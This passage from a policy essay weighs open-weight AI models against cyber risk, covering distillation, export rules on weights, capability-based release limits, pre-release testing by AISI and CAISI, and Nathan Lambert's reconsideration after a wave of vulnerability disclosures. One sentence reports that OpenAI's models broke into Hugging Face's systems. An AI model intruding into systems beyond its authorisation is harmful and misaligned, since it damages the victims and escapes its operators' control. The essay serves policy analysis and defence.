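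This matters most to the small group with a rented server. Alibaba still has the capability and can offer it to any customer it chooses. Chip controls aimed at China could delay that capability only until Alibaba finished the model.

Other Chinese laboratories might also distill Qwen4-Max through its API. Alibaba may try to prevent that, as American companies do, but American restrictions on access don't apply to a Chinese company's model. A strong Chinese model could therefore replace Claude or GPT as a teacher even if nobody can download it.

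### Laws on publishing weights

The United States briefly had an export rule for model weights, but it didn't cover open-weight models. In January 2025, the Biden administration required licenses to export the weights of closed models trained with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP. The Commerce Department exempted published weights because it judged that the economic and social benefits of open publication outweighed the risks at the time.

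The rule also exempted closed models less capable than the best open-weight model. The department reasoned that nobody with harmful aims would bother to obtain such weights when they could download better ones. The rule would therefore have covered fewer closed models as open-weight models improved.

Even without its exemption for published weights, the rule wouldn't have covered GLM-5.3, today's most worrying open-weight model. GLM-5's pre-training used about a fifteenth of the rule's compute threshold, and most of GLM-5.3's hacking ability came from later training, so training compute was a poor guide to danger in this case. American export law also has little power over a Chinese company that publishes its own model.

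In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it.

GLM-5.3 revived the debate in Washington. Axios reported in August 2026 that the Trump administration seemed to be considering ways to regulate open models, although it had recently expressed support for them. On August 17, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with hacking skills near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells closed models that compete with open ones, so it would benefit from restrictions.

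An American ban on publishing weights would apply to Amazon but not to Moonshot. It would have stopped the release of Ergo, which didn't shorten the delay on general ability. A ban could matter if an American developer were about to publish a model well ahead of the Chinese ones, as Meta might have been in 2024. A ban would probably face a constitutional challenge, because American courts have treated code as protected speech.

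Washington could instead forbid American companies to use or host Chinese models. This might reduce the developers' income and the risk of hidden flaws in American systems, but attackers could still download the weights. *Red Lines* (2026), a CNAS report on the security risks of China's advanced AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable open-weight models. Any of them can end the delay for everyone by releasing its weights, so pressure on one or two would achieve little unless they were clearly ahead.

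The Chinese government could do more, since it has authority over most of the leading publishers. Chinese authorities have reportedly discussed limiting foreign access to the country's advanced models. If they had blocked K3.1 Pro and every other strong Chinese release, abilities that appear at Ergo's score would have become downloadable on December 1 instead of November 4 or earlier. Abilities that appear at higher scores would still be unavailable. Such a limit would not slow Chinese laboratories, so it might lengthen the delay for criminals but not for the companies that U.S. chip controls target.

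### What openness is good for

The strongest practical argument for open weights is that they give users control over their own tools. AISI notes that users can run these models privately, without sending data to the developer, and adapt them to particular tasks. Vonk adds that nobody can take the model away, raise its price or quietly change it. American customers lost access to a closed model, Fable 5, in June 2026, when a government order led Anthropic to take it offline for 18 days.

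Researchers also need the weights to study how a model works internally, because they have to inspect or change its parameters, which an API doesn't allow. AISI says some of its safety work depends on this access.

Defenders against cyberattacks sometimes need an open model because the safeguards on closed models block their work. After OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, safeguards kept leading American models from being used in the investigation. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead, according to Axios. A restricted-access program could have solved this if Hugging Face had already been a member, but victims of an attack can't always wait for approval.

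Open models also put pressure on prices. In August, DeepLearning.AI compared models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. GLM-5.3 scored 60 at $0.68 per task, while Claude Opus 5 scored 63 at $2.34.

Most of these benefits don't depend on having the latest abilities. A hospital that wants to keep its records private can usually manage with a model that is six months old, and so can many researchers. This is the best argument for limits based on dangerous capabilities instead of limits on open models in general. A developer would test each model for a few abilities, such as building complete attacks, and hold back only the models that pass a set level. Few honest users would lose anything they need if models were held back for their ability to help with biological weapons. The choice is harder for hacking, because defenders want the same new abilities as attackers, and just as soon.

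Outsiders can test a model before its weights are released, as they did with Kimi K3. UK AISI and CAISI published their results on July 23, 2026, a week after Moonshot launched the model and four days before the planned release of its weights. K3 had built no complete attacks, so a limit based on complete attacks would not have stopped the release. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 came on September 17, 20 days after that model's weights were released and too late to hold them back.

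DeepLearning.AI cites the K3 result as a sign that alarm about open models may be exaggerated. That reassurance lasted only about five weeks, until Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. Because further training can add abilities after a release, a capability limit also needs a safety margin, which will hold back some models that would have proved harmless.

### Lambert's second thoughts on hacking

Nathan Lambert, one of the best-known defenders of open models, argued in early October 2026 that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview's weights had been public in April. He expected that hacking would have increased, but as a faster version of existing trends rather than a sudden change. GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level, and more than a month after its weights became public there was little public evidence of serious new harm. Lambert thought this weakened the case for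 banning open models, according to an article on GLM-5.3 by the hosting company Donweb.

A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, including one in GitLab, a service that many companies use to manage their code. People began to call the wave "Black October". On October 30, Lambert (2026) returned to the argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* and largely stood by it, but admitted to being nervous. Lambert now expected an expensive, forced change in how the industry works with software, and no longer thought "fine" was the right word for it. Lambert also gave more credit to those in the AI safety community who had warned of instability without predicting collapse.

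Part of Lambert's original case still holds, because an exploit is only one step in an attack. Someone with a working exploit for Firefox still has to set up a malicious page, get people to visit it and profit from the stolen files. These steps give defenders some chances to interfere.

But GLM-5.3's first weeks are a poor test of what an open Mythos Preview would have done in April. By the time GLM-5.3's weights came out, organizations with early access to Mythos Preview had spent almost five months finding vulnerabilities. An open release in April would have given attackers the same ability before that work began. The lack of attacks publicly linked to GLM-5.3 is also weak evidence that none happened, because an attacker who runs a private copy leaves no record with any AI provider.

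Black October doesn't prove the opposite either. Researchers usually disclose flaws so that someone can fix them, and they may have found many of the ones in Black October with closed models. A rise in disclosures can mean that defenders are making progress, though it also gives attackers more fixes to study.

AISI recommends using the time that open-weight models lag behind closed ones to prepare. It doesn't think any current method makes an open-weight release safe, but expects several methods to reduce the risk meaningfully, especially in combination. These methods cover how developers train the model, what safeguards they add, who audits it and who gets access. AISI also repeats advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that organizations should put basic security measures in place and use AI in their own defense.
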